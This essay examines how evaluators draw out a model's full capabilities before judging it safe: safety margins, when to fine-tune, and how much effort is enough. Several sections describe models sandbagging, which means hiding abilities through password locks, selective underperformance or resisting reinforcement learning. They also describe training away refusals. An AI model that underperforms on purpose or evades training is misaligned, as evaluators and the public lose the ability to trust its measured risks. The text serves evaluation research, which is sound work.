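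The network's guidance also excludes red teaming, expert assessments of professional skill, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and uplift studies. It doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results either. Leaving out interpretation is awkward because the advice depends so heavily on a test's purpose. An evaluator can follow every step for a fair comparison of two models, and a reader may still mistake the higher score for the most that model can do.

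For evaluators with few resources, the network leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing count as good practice, and what evaluators should do first if they can't do everything. Both questions matter for elicitation because tuning can take far more computing than the final test. Trying ten prompts on 70 questions, three times each, takes 2,100 answers, while running the best prompt five times on the 25 evaluation questions takes only 125.

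The evaluator could run a smaller search by trying each of the ten prompts once on 20 of the tuning questions, then running the best three on all 70 questions three times each. That takes 830 answers, about 40% as many. It would probably find a good prompt, but it could also discard the best one after an unlucky first round. That risk might well be worth taking when comparing two commercial products, but it is harder to justify in a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability.

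NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift studies, in which participants do much of the elicitation themselves. They write the prompts, judge the answers and decide when to try again, so their time, training and access to the model partly determine how much of the model's ability the study brings out.

The time, instruction and model that participants get should also depend on the study's purpose. Beginners who get two hours with an ordinary chatbot and no instruction may show what a casual user would gain. To estimate what a determined beginner could gain, researchers would have to follow the advice in NIST's misuse draft on time and prompting practice, and perhaps also provide a helpful-only model.

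## Whether to measure the model as it is or as others could make it

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is safe to release has to decide which version to measure. The version the developer plans to sell may refuse most requests to attack a server. The evaluator's version may have better tools and no refusals. An attacker might build a more capable version than either, and software released next year could make all three more capable.

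### Four quantities and one threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 50% of runs on a set of server break-in tasks.

| What the score represents | Version of the model | Success rate | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance as deployed | The finished product, with its refusals and standard tools | 5% | No |
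| Performance after the evaluator's best effort | No refusals, and the best scaffold the team could build in a month | 41% | No |
| Performance a given threat actor could reach | An amateur with a subscription | 15% | No |
| Performance a given threat actor could reach | A state agency that has stolen the weights | 54% | Yes |
| Performance reachable later | The same model with the tools of a year from now | 58% | Yes |

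The developer could truthfully report any of the first three figures and conclude that the model needs no further safeguards. The 5% fairly describes what ordinary customers will get on release day, but it is weak evidence of what a thief could do.

An evaluator can directly measure the product as it is and the best version they can make themselves. They can only approximate what an attacker would achieve, and they must forecast next year's performance. The U.S. draft on misuse targets the evaluator's best effort and the attacker's performance. METR targets a limited version of the forecast, and the international network targets whichever of the four suits the purpose of the test.

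### The argument for allowing for later improvement

The case for looking beyond today's score rests on three premises:

- Models stay in use after their evaluation.
- Elicitation methods improve in the meantime, and the improvements work on existing models.
- Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released.

If all three premises are true, a developer who publishes a model's weights is also releasing every stronger version that others will later build from them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts the third premise, noting that wide release severely limits a developer's options for rolling back a model or preventing others from modifying it.

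The argument is weaker for a model that the developer serves only through an API, which lets customers send requests without receiving the weights. Methods still improve while the model is in use, and customers can write new prompts and scaffolds. But the developer decides how long the model stays available and whether customers can fine-tune it, and can monitor what they do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested that developers who monitor requests and answers, and block risky enhancements, may need smaller safety margins and less exhaustive testing.

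The third premise holds only if somebody steals the weights, because otherwise the developer can restrict the model or withdraw it. But withdrawal helps only after the developer notices the new ability, and some attackers need to succeed only once. The margin for an API model therefore has to cover the time between someone discovering a better method and the developer responding, which might be weeks or months.

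Withdrawing a model also achieves less if attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models with published weights, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer withdraws a model after a year, comparable weights may already be public.

METR's protocol allows for these differences by basing the adjustment on the decision the developer is making. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to consider what others might achieve by fine-tuning them, and one that plans to train a larger model has to consider whether it could keep that model safely.

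### How large later gains have been

METR (2024) tried to measure the gains with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It ran them on 195 tasks in 12 families, which included repairing servers, writing code and answering hard science questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. METR had used none of these tasks to develop the agents. The simplest agent could only run commands and Python code. The most elaborate one could also browse the web and edit files, and at each step it generated eight possible actions. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, then chose among these actions.

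With the simplest agent, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size. METR's improvements then raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both scores had a margin of error of about six points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points.

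The large gain from OpenAI's training supports METR's advice to fine-tune a model before testing it. METR also concluded, more tentatively, that dramatic further gains are hard to get once somebody has done this well. But the study had several weaknesses, which could bias its results in different directions. METR picked tasks on which it expected these particular agents to differ, which probably exaggerated the gains. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service and didn't try several obvious techniques, so it may have missed other gains.

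AISI's claim that elicitation can have the same effect as five to twenty times more training compute matches the headline figure in Epoch AI's web summary of the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues. The study used published results, not new experiments, for 14 techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and teaching a model to use a web browser. Davidson and colleagues converted these results where they could into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C and given the technique performs as well as a model trained with compute C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

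For example, a model with six billion parameters generated 100 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and a second model picked the most promising one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved results by more than that increase in compute did. Most of the techniques improved results by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

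The elicitation gap can fall outside the range of "five to twenty". Many of the estimates are lower bounds, so the gap could exceed 20. Each estimate describes a particular technique on particular benchmarks, which the technique's inventors had often chosen. Training a model to follow instructions improved results by a factor of more than 3,900 on one measure and not at all on many others. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in individual estimates, and they suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. An evaluator who already lets the model reason step by step and use tools has included part of the gain in the results and shouldn't count it again as a future improvement.

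Both studies predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1, and put the gain at roughly a factor of ten on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary API customers could not have added this training themselves, but someone with the weights and enough skill might have, so the gain matters most for models whose weights have been released or stolen.

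More recent measurements conflict on how much scaffolds help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold. The advantage later seemed to shrink, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the best agents were running out of hard tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant benefit from two commercial scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in METR's simple loop, and GPT-5 did, if anything, slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold.

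*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 percentage points on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks was six points. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

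The gaps may be small because developers now do much of this work in training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding hand-designed structure to a strong coding agent often made it worse. It hypothesizes that training had already taught such agents to search for solutions and recover from mistakes. But some simple changes still help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small change to an agent's prompt raised the average score in all four configurations tested on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, though it also used more tokens. The same change made little difference on another benchmark.

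The clearest evidence that methods improve comes from studies in which AI systems do the elicitation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. These raised its score from about 0.49 to 0.76 on average, and to 0.91 in the best case. Some of the gains were larger than those from switching to a stronger model without a scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents train base models, which have had only their initial training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models, while three weaker agents achieved almost nothing. As agents get better at this work, people with little expertise may be able to improve an old model in ways that now require specialists.

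### Turning the evidence into a safety margin

Under METR's protocol, the developer adds the margin to the measured score before comparing the total with the threshold. The invented model scored 41% after the evaluator's best effort. Adding the eight points from METR's 2024 study gives 49%, just below the 50% threshold. Adding 16 points, the upper end of the plausible range, gives 57%.

A margin can also depend on how long the model will be available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements provide an extra factor of three in efficiency each year. To apply this to the break-in score, the developer has to know how the score rises with training compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 20 percentage points. A factor of three then adds 20 × log₁₀(3), or about 10 points, so the model would score about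 46% after six months and 51% after a year. On this estimate, a developer that serves the model through an API and retests it every six months could stay below the threshold, but one that publishes the weights could not.

The calculation depends on its assumptions, and a 10-point margin would have been too small for the invented model, which actually reaches 58% after a year. Percentage points are also an awkward unit, since a model that already scores 90% cannot gain 16 more. METR prefers a continuous scale such as its time horizon, partly because developers can state a safety margin in the same units.

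Another method is to trigger safeguards at a lower level of performance. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the safeguards long before it could do the tasks reliably.

In Practice 5.3 of its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate before release and the risk in actual use. This is broader than METR's adjustment to a capability score because it applies to the risk that remains after the developer has added safeguards and chosen how to release the model. It can therefore cover new ways of getting around the safeguards as well as new ways of improving the model. The institute recommends a larger margin for risks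 that are more severe or less certain, but gives no figures or method for calculating one.

METR's margin is easier to check. Evaluators must declare that they believe it is sufficient, and METR recommends testing that belief later by having another team try to improve the model and by comparing the model's actual performance with the projection. A developer can't check an estimate of misuse risk this way, because serious misuse is rare and often hidden. The U.S. draft also mentions attackers' extra resources twice, in its discussion of how developers interpret capability tests and in its definition of the margin. A developer could count them both times, or leave them out of both steps by assuming each time that the other step covers them.

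### Whether older models are a guide to newer ones

Basing a margin on past data means assuming that a new model will respond to elicitation much as earlier models did. METR's eight-point figure comes from a version of GPT-4 released in 2023. If developers now build into their models most of what scaffolds used to add, a margin based on that figure may be too large. It may also be much too small, because no study of 2023 scaffolds could have shown how much reasoning training would add. Starace's results suggest that even models released at about the same time can need quite different margins.

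Developers can, however, keep re-estimating the margin from recent models and test it before relying on it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) shows how this might work. It fits a curve to the performance that post-trained models reach at each level of initial training compute, and checks the curve against models from the following period. A developer could likewise set a margin using last year's models and check whether it would have covered this year's gains from elicitation.

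METR has made a less formal check of this kind. It had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and it later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was in line with the existing trend. But METR's forecast was about the developer's next model, not about what outsiders could get GPT-5 to do.

Regular re-estimation works well when methods improve gradually, but it gives little protection against a sudden advance. The developer of an API model can retest it when a major new method appears and withdraw it if necessary, so a modest margin may be enough. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a developer that plans to release them has good reason to use the upper end of the estimates. It could also offer the model through an API first, as the U.S. draft suggests, and see what users manage to do with it before deciding whether to release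 the weights.

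## Whether guidelines should require fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people will train the model further, so it seems prudent for an evaluator to try this first. The guidelines disagree on whether evaluators must fine-tune the model. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning before any test, and NIST AI 800-1 lists it as one way to maximise performance, but AISI's protocol post and the international network's advice do not call for it. Part of the difference comes from the intended readers, since NIST wrote mainly for developers and the network for outside testers.

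"Fine-tuning" also covers efforts of very different sizes. An evaluator can train a model on a single worked solution at little cost, while *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A guideline that only tells evaluators to fine-tune the model doesn't specify how much effort is required.

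### How training brings out an ability

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator gives the model examples of the task done well. For the agent that breaks into servers, an example might be the full transcript of a successful break-in by a person or a stronger model. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of that transcript. If x is the task and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the good answer, training reduces the quantity

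loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

A model that has an ability but does not show it gives good answers a low probability, so its loss on those answers is high. The smallest change that lowers the loss may be to stop suppressing the ability, which can take far fewer examples than learning it from scratch.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, but not worked solutions. The model tries the tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers.

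The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. An agent that breaks into a server in 5% of its attempts would produce about 32 successes in a round of 640. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of even one success in a round would be about 6%. In most rounds the researchers would then train the model on 64 failures picked at random.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

Suppose a model fails a biology test, trains on a thousand biology problems and then passes. The training may have uncovered knowledge the model already had, or may have taught it that knowledge. To distinguish these cases, Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not contain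 a French–English dictionary. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that someone with the weights could easily get by fine-tuning.

An evaluator can use the amount of training a gain required to help judge whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or taught a new one, though no test separates the two cleanly. A model cannot learn to program from one transcript, so a large gain across many new programming problems after training on one suggests that the ability was already there. The evaluator can also give a comparable model the same training and see whether it gains as much.

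Even a small amount of training can teach a model something new. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by AISI researchers, most models came close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe after training on one successful game. The opponent was a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating that game.

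An attacker who has a model's weights can use a skill whether fine-tuning revealed it or taught it. An evaluator concerned about such attackers should count both kinds of skill, provided the attacker has the resources to do the same training. The distinction matters more when the evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding a skill, or what a customer who can only write prompts could get from it. A score obtained after heavy fine-tuning would overstate what that customer could do.

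### The case for each position

The best reason to require fine-tuning is that some attackers will do it. A test that uses only prompts measures a weaker system than the one those attackers would build. Refusals and sandbagging can also persist through many prompts, and the evaluator cannot know whether the next prompt would have worked. Fine-tuning depends less on the evaluator guessing the right words.

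Those who would accept prompting alone can point out that most outside evaluators have no permission to train closed models. Good demonstrations take expert labour, and for open-ended research it may be impossible to write an ideal answer. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning models often develop their own styles of reasoning, which training on another model's answers could disrupt. Training might then make the model worse, or it might teach the model the dangerous skill, and the developer would restrict a product over an ability its customers could never have reached. Supporters of prompting alone would say that using a helpful-only model removes the refusals without these problems.

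### Two arguments for believing a low score

Imagine that a helpful-only version of the server agent does badly in its tests. The argument for believing the result without fine-tuning has three premises:

1. The evaluator has listed the ways in which the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating human limitations, or sandbagging.
2. Training the model to be helpful removed most of these, because the same behaviour would have appeared during that training.
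3. Whatever could have survived, above all sandbagging aimed narrowly at dangerous tasks, is unlikely in this model.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The evaluator might support it by showing that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems, as models usually do.

An evaluator who fine-tunes the model on similar tasks can rely on different premises:

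1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Underperformance that the training penalises goes away.

These premises can fail too. A model might sandbag on just one of ten dangerous tasks. If the evaluator randomly splits the tasks evenly between the training and test sets, there is an even chance that the training set omits the sandbagged task. The second premise fails when the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers are less capable than the model, because the model can then give mediocre answers without penalty. The third fails if the model resists training or never makes a good attempt during reinforcement learning.

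Both arguments concern a model that does less than it can. Neither establishes an upper limit on the capability a skilled attacker could add. To estimate that limit, the evaluator has to compare their own training with the attacker's, as NIST's draft on misuse suggests.

### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the premises about training by fine-tuning password-locked models. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. In programming, for instance, a seven-billion-parameter model imitated a one-billion-parameter model. The four main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

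On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Examples from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them far below their full ability no matter how many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The result is direct evidence against taking the second premise for granted.

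Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that training had few successes to reinforce. In a toy task, unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as many examples when models had learned to hide it from the start of their training rather than afterwards. Abilities that a model hides strategically, rather than because it was trained to, might be even harder to unlock.

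The earlier study could not show that fine-tuning works better than prompting, because the researchers had not specifically tried to build password locks that resist clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary password-locked models and on more robust ones, whose training had altered their internal representations as well as their answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the hidden ability of both types, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more robust models. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should prefer fine-tuning wherever they can use it.

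Newer results are less one-sided. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four open models were instructed to underperform on MMLU. The researchers then tried to recover the models' accuracy by either putting five correctly answered questions in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on four.

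| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% |

Fine-tuning did clearly better than the prompt on two models and slightly better on a third, but the prompt did better on Qwen3-32B. Four examples may have been too few, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds on the same benchmark. The fine-tuning results also varied between trials, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 percentage points, so an evaluator who trained a model only once could easily be misled.

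On Mistral models that had learned to hide abilities, whether prompting or fine-tuning worked better depended on the type of lock. With ordinary password-locking, five examples in the prompt brought accuracy to between 51% and 58%, while fine-tuning reached only 18% to 39%. With the more robust type, fine-tuning reached 29% to 58% and five-example prompts reached 27% to 28%. Even then, starting the model's answer for it did slightly better than fine-tuning on one of the two models.

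Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results in the MMLU experiment by training only the model components whose links to related components weakened most during sandbagging. This recovered 64% to 77% accuracy across the four models, but it requires access to the model's internals. For evaluators with ordinary access, it makes sense to try both prompting and fine-tuning and keep the higher score, as METR already recommends for different versions of a model.

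### A game with sandbaggers and honest models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, which an evaluator in practice does not. Taylor and colleagues set up a game to find out how much that knowledge matters. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign, and a blue team had to tell them apart. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many tests by imitating a weaker model, and the other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to provoke false accusations.

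The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity. It classified one model in five correctly. It accused all three benign models and judged only Cedar, which was not benign, fit to deploy. Prompting caused much of the error, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did when given new prompts, even when the prompts were unrelated to the task.

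The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. It used one demonstration for each test, hoping this would recover a sandbagger's hidden abilities without improving a benign model much. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it correctly and withdrew its accusation against one benign model. But the team became less sure about Oak, which it had no time to train on the relevant task, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one capture-the-flag demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

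Training also caused false positives. One benign model gained ten points on a set of hard science questions. The blue team's trusted reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks, which made the team doubt that a gain proved anything. The method probably exaggerated these gains, since the team trained on the demonstration many times and kept whichever version scored best on the test itself. Oak's result is also ambiguous. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so more than 20 of the 35 points it gained came from something other than the ability that the red team had hidden.

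These false positives matter a great deal when accusing a developer of rigging a model, but less when measuring capability. If a benign model gains ten points on new questions after seeing one example, its earlier score was too low, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommended that developers train models on the same kind of task as the test.

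The game also weakens the case for relying on a helpful-only model. The blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved, and performance on most tests declined. Earlier studies had found that such training could reveal hidden abilities, but they often used training material much closer to the tests. Cedar's mistakes also closely resembled those of a real, weaker model, so a normal-looking profile of scores is weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

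Oak is a counterexample to the first premise about training. Training Cedar on one science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but training Oak on other kinds of task barely changed its score. An evaluator therefore has to train on the same kind of task they are worried about, and general fine-tuning of the sort METR describes as basic may not be enough to expose selective sandbagging.

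The study cannot give an error rate, since it involved one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model, and the red team had trained them directly to underperform. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might be easier to catch if it reasoned about the plan in writing, or harder to catch if it adapted to the evaluator's methods.

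Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied one way a model might adapt: it could avoid trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, leaving training with nothing good to reward. They trained models to do this on selected tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning in simulated biosecurity and AI research work but still performed normally on related tasks. Leading models without this training could also reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained, though this does not show that they could do it successfully. Still, a guideline should not treat unsuccessful reinforcement learning as proof that a model lacks an ability, particularly if good demonstrations exist and nobody has tried them.

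### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI did the expensive kind of fine-tuning before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

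The retraining began with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and preserved general ability. For biology, it continued with specialist questions and practice using a web browser. Scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

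In cybersecurity, training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges achieved little. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model failed every time in the larger simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and methods for choosing among several attempts or actions added no more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. Most of the remaining failures were general mistakes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

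The contrast suggests that fine-tuning helps most when a model refuses the task or has had little practice with the tools it needs, and that a developer's earlier training can already have produced much of the gain. But Wallace and colleagues had to fine-tune gpt-oss to confirm this, so a developer with a different model cannot safely rely on their result instead of running the experiment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

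These results are unusually strong evidence about what an attacker could have done in 2025, because few evaluators could match OpenAI's training methods. They are weaker evidence about later years, and Wallace and colleagues conceded that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple.

### Who can fine-tune a closed model

Anyone can download gpt-oss and repeat a small version of this experiment. With a closed model, an outside evaluator depends on the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

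- Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, possibly from a helpful-only version or with safety filters switched off.
- Grey-box: the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to different tokens.
- White-box: the evaluator can also inspect and change the model's internal activity and decide what quantity the training should reduce.

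The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access meets the Code's lowest standard (current best practice) and that fine-tuning belongs to the next one up (the state of the art). If they are right, a company could meet the Code's best-practice standard without letting outside evaluators fine-tune its model.

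Some companies have gone further. Charnock and colleagues found a precedent for outsiders fine-tuning a leading closed model on their own data, and AISI says it fine-tunes both proprietary and open models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their survey dates from January 2026 and relies on public information, so evaluators may have had broader access privately or since then.

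A lack of time can limit fine-tuning as much as a lack of permission. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, a prepared team might train a model on a few demonstrations, but it could not assemble specialist data and run an experiment like OpenAI's. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

Developers have reasons to be careful with this access, because an evaluator could misuse a model after training away its safeguards, or leak the data and methods used to do it. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can keep these risks small by running the training on their own servers, so that the weights never leave, and by using confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire. They think companies could offer grey-box access now. A developer that disagrees could train the model itself on demonstrations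 from the evaluator and return it for testing, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had trained it properly.

### Possible rules

A rule that every evaluator must fine-tune every model would be impossible for many of them to follow, and pointless when a company is only choosing a chatbot. With no rule at all, a developer could publish weights without trying the method that attackers are especially likely to use on them. A guideline could instead tie the requirement to the situation:

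| Situation | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The developer will publish the weights, or expects attackers who could steal them | Train the model for the dangerous task, with resources close to the attacker's |
| Customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service | Let evaluators use at least the same service, and test what it makes possible |
| The developer will rely on a low score to justify weaker safeguards | Train on a few good demonstrations of the same kind of task, then test on held-out tasks |
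| The model refuses the test tasks | Use a helpful-only version, or train the refusals away |
| A buyer is comparing ordinary products | No fine-tuning |

The AI Evaluator Forum already recommends something close to the second rule, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The auditing game is a strong argument against requiring fine-tuning in the third situation only when the evaluator suspects sandbagging, though such a rule might seem to save work. Before it could train the models, the blue team considered Cedar the least suspicious of the five, so the rule would have exempted a model that was sandbagging and required fine-tuning for three that were not. Evaluators can establish how a developer intends to use a low score much more easily than whether the model is sandbagging.

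Following the third rule should usually take modest effort, because a handful of demonstrations can be enough when the answers are long, though multiple-choice tests may need hundreds. For some tasks, including some open-ended research, nobody can write a good demonstration or even judge an answer reliably, so nobody could follow the rule well. A developer that relies on prompting for those tasks has less reason to believe a low score and should leave a larger safety margin.

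For a closed model, an outside evaluator without training access could not meet any of the first three requirements. A guideline would have to require the developer to meet them and the evaluator to supply the test tasks and check the result.

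## How much effort and scaffolding is enough

Evaluators who have chosen prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning still have to decide when to stop, because they could always try another prompt or pay for a longer run. The government guidance does not include a rule for this.

Evaluators could define "enough" in at least four ways. They could stop after using a fixed amount of staff time or tokens, when the remaining failures satisfy some rule, when the score levels off, or when a second team tries and does no better. Evaluators could meet any of these definitions and still miss the ability they are testing for.

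Suppose the agent that breaks into servers finds an old password early in a long run and needs it hours later. By then the scaffold has condensed the record of the run to save space and dropped the password, so the agent fails. It would get in if the scaffold kept a separate file of notes, but the evaluators don't know this.

| Definition of enough | How the evaluators meet it and still miss the ability |
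|---|---|
| A fixed budget | They spend the planned month on prompts and never change how the scaffold handles memory |
| A stopping rule based on failures | They fix the bugs and refusals, and classify the forgotten password as a real failure, which METR's rules let them leave after an unsuccessful attempt to fix it |
| A plateau in scores | They raise the token limit, but the agent spends the extra tokens looking for things it has already found |
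| No improvement by a second team | The other team uses the same toolkit with the same memory settings and gets the same result |

A fixed budget is the easiest of these to plan and audit, but it measures only the evaluators' effort. Under METR's rule, evaluators look at what went wrong, but they can't catch a problem that nobody recognises in a transcript. Using a second team comes closest to testing what METR wants to know, which is whether somebody else could quickly do better. If the second team fails to improve the result, that is stronger evidence when it works differently from the first. If each team had a 30% chance of noticing the memory problem, two independent teams would both miss it 49% of the time, and five would all miss it 17% of the time. Teams that share software and habits would be more likely to all miss it.

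### What a run of failures can rule out

The simplest way to put in more effort is to run the agent again. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will therefore usually see only failures, even though an attacker who makes 100 will usually succeed.

By the same arithmetic, a few failures prove little. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p ≈ 0.26, so at 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts still allow a success rate of up to 26%. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take 149 failures in a row. At $10 a run, the average cost in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that is about $1,500 for one task and just over $100,000 for 70 tasks. The International Network for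 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the number of attempts affects pass@k, but it doesn't suggest a number.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, and real attempts share a model, a scaffold and usually a prompt. Suppose an evaluator could use any of ten prompts. With two of them the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and with the other eight it never succeeds. The average success rate is 2%, but the value of further attempts depends on how the evaluator makes them:

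| Number of attempts | Independent attempts at 2% | All with one prompt, chosen at random | Spread evenly over the ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 19% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | 20% | 88% |

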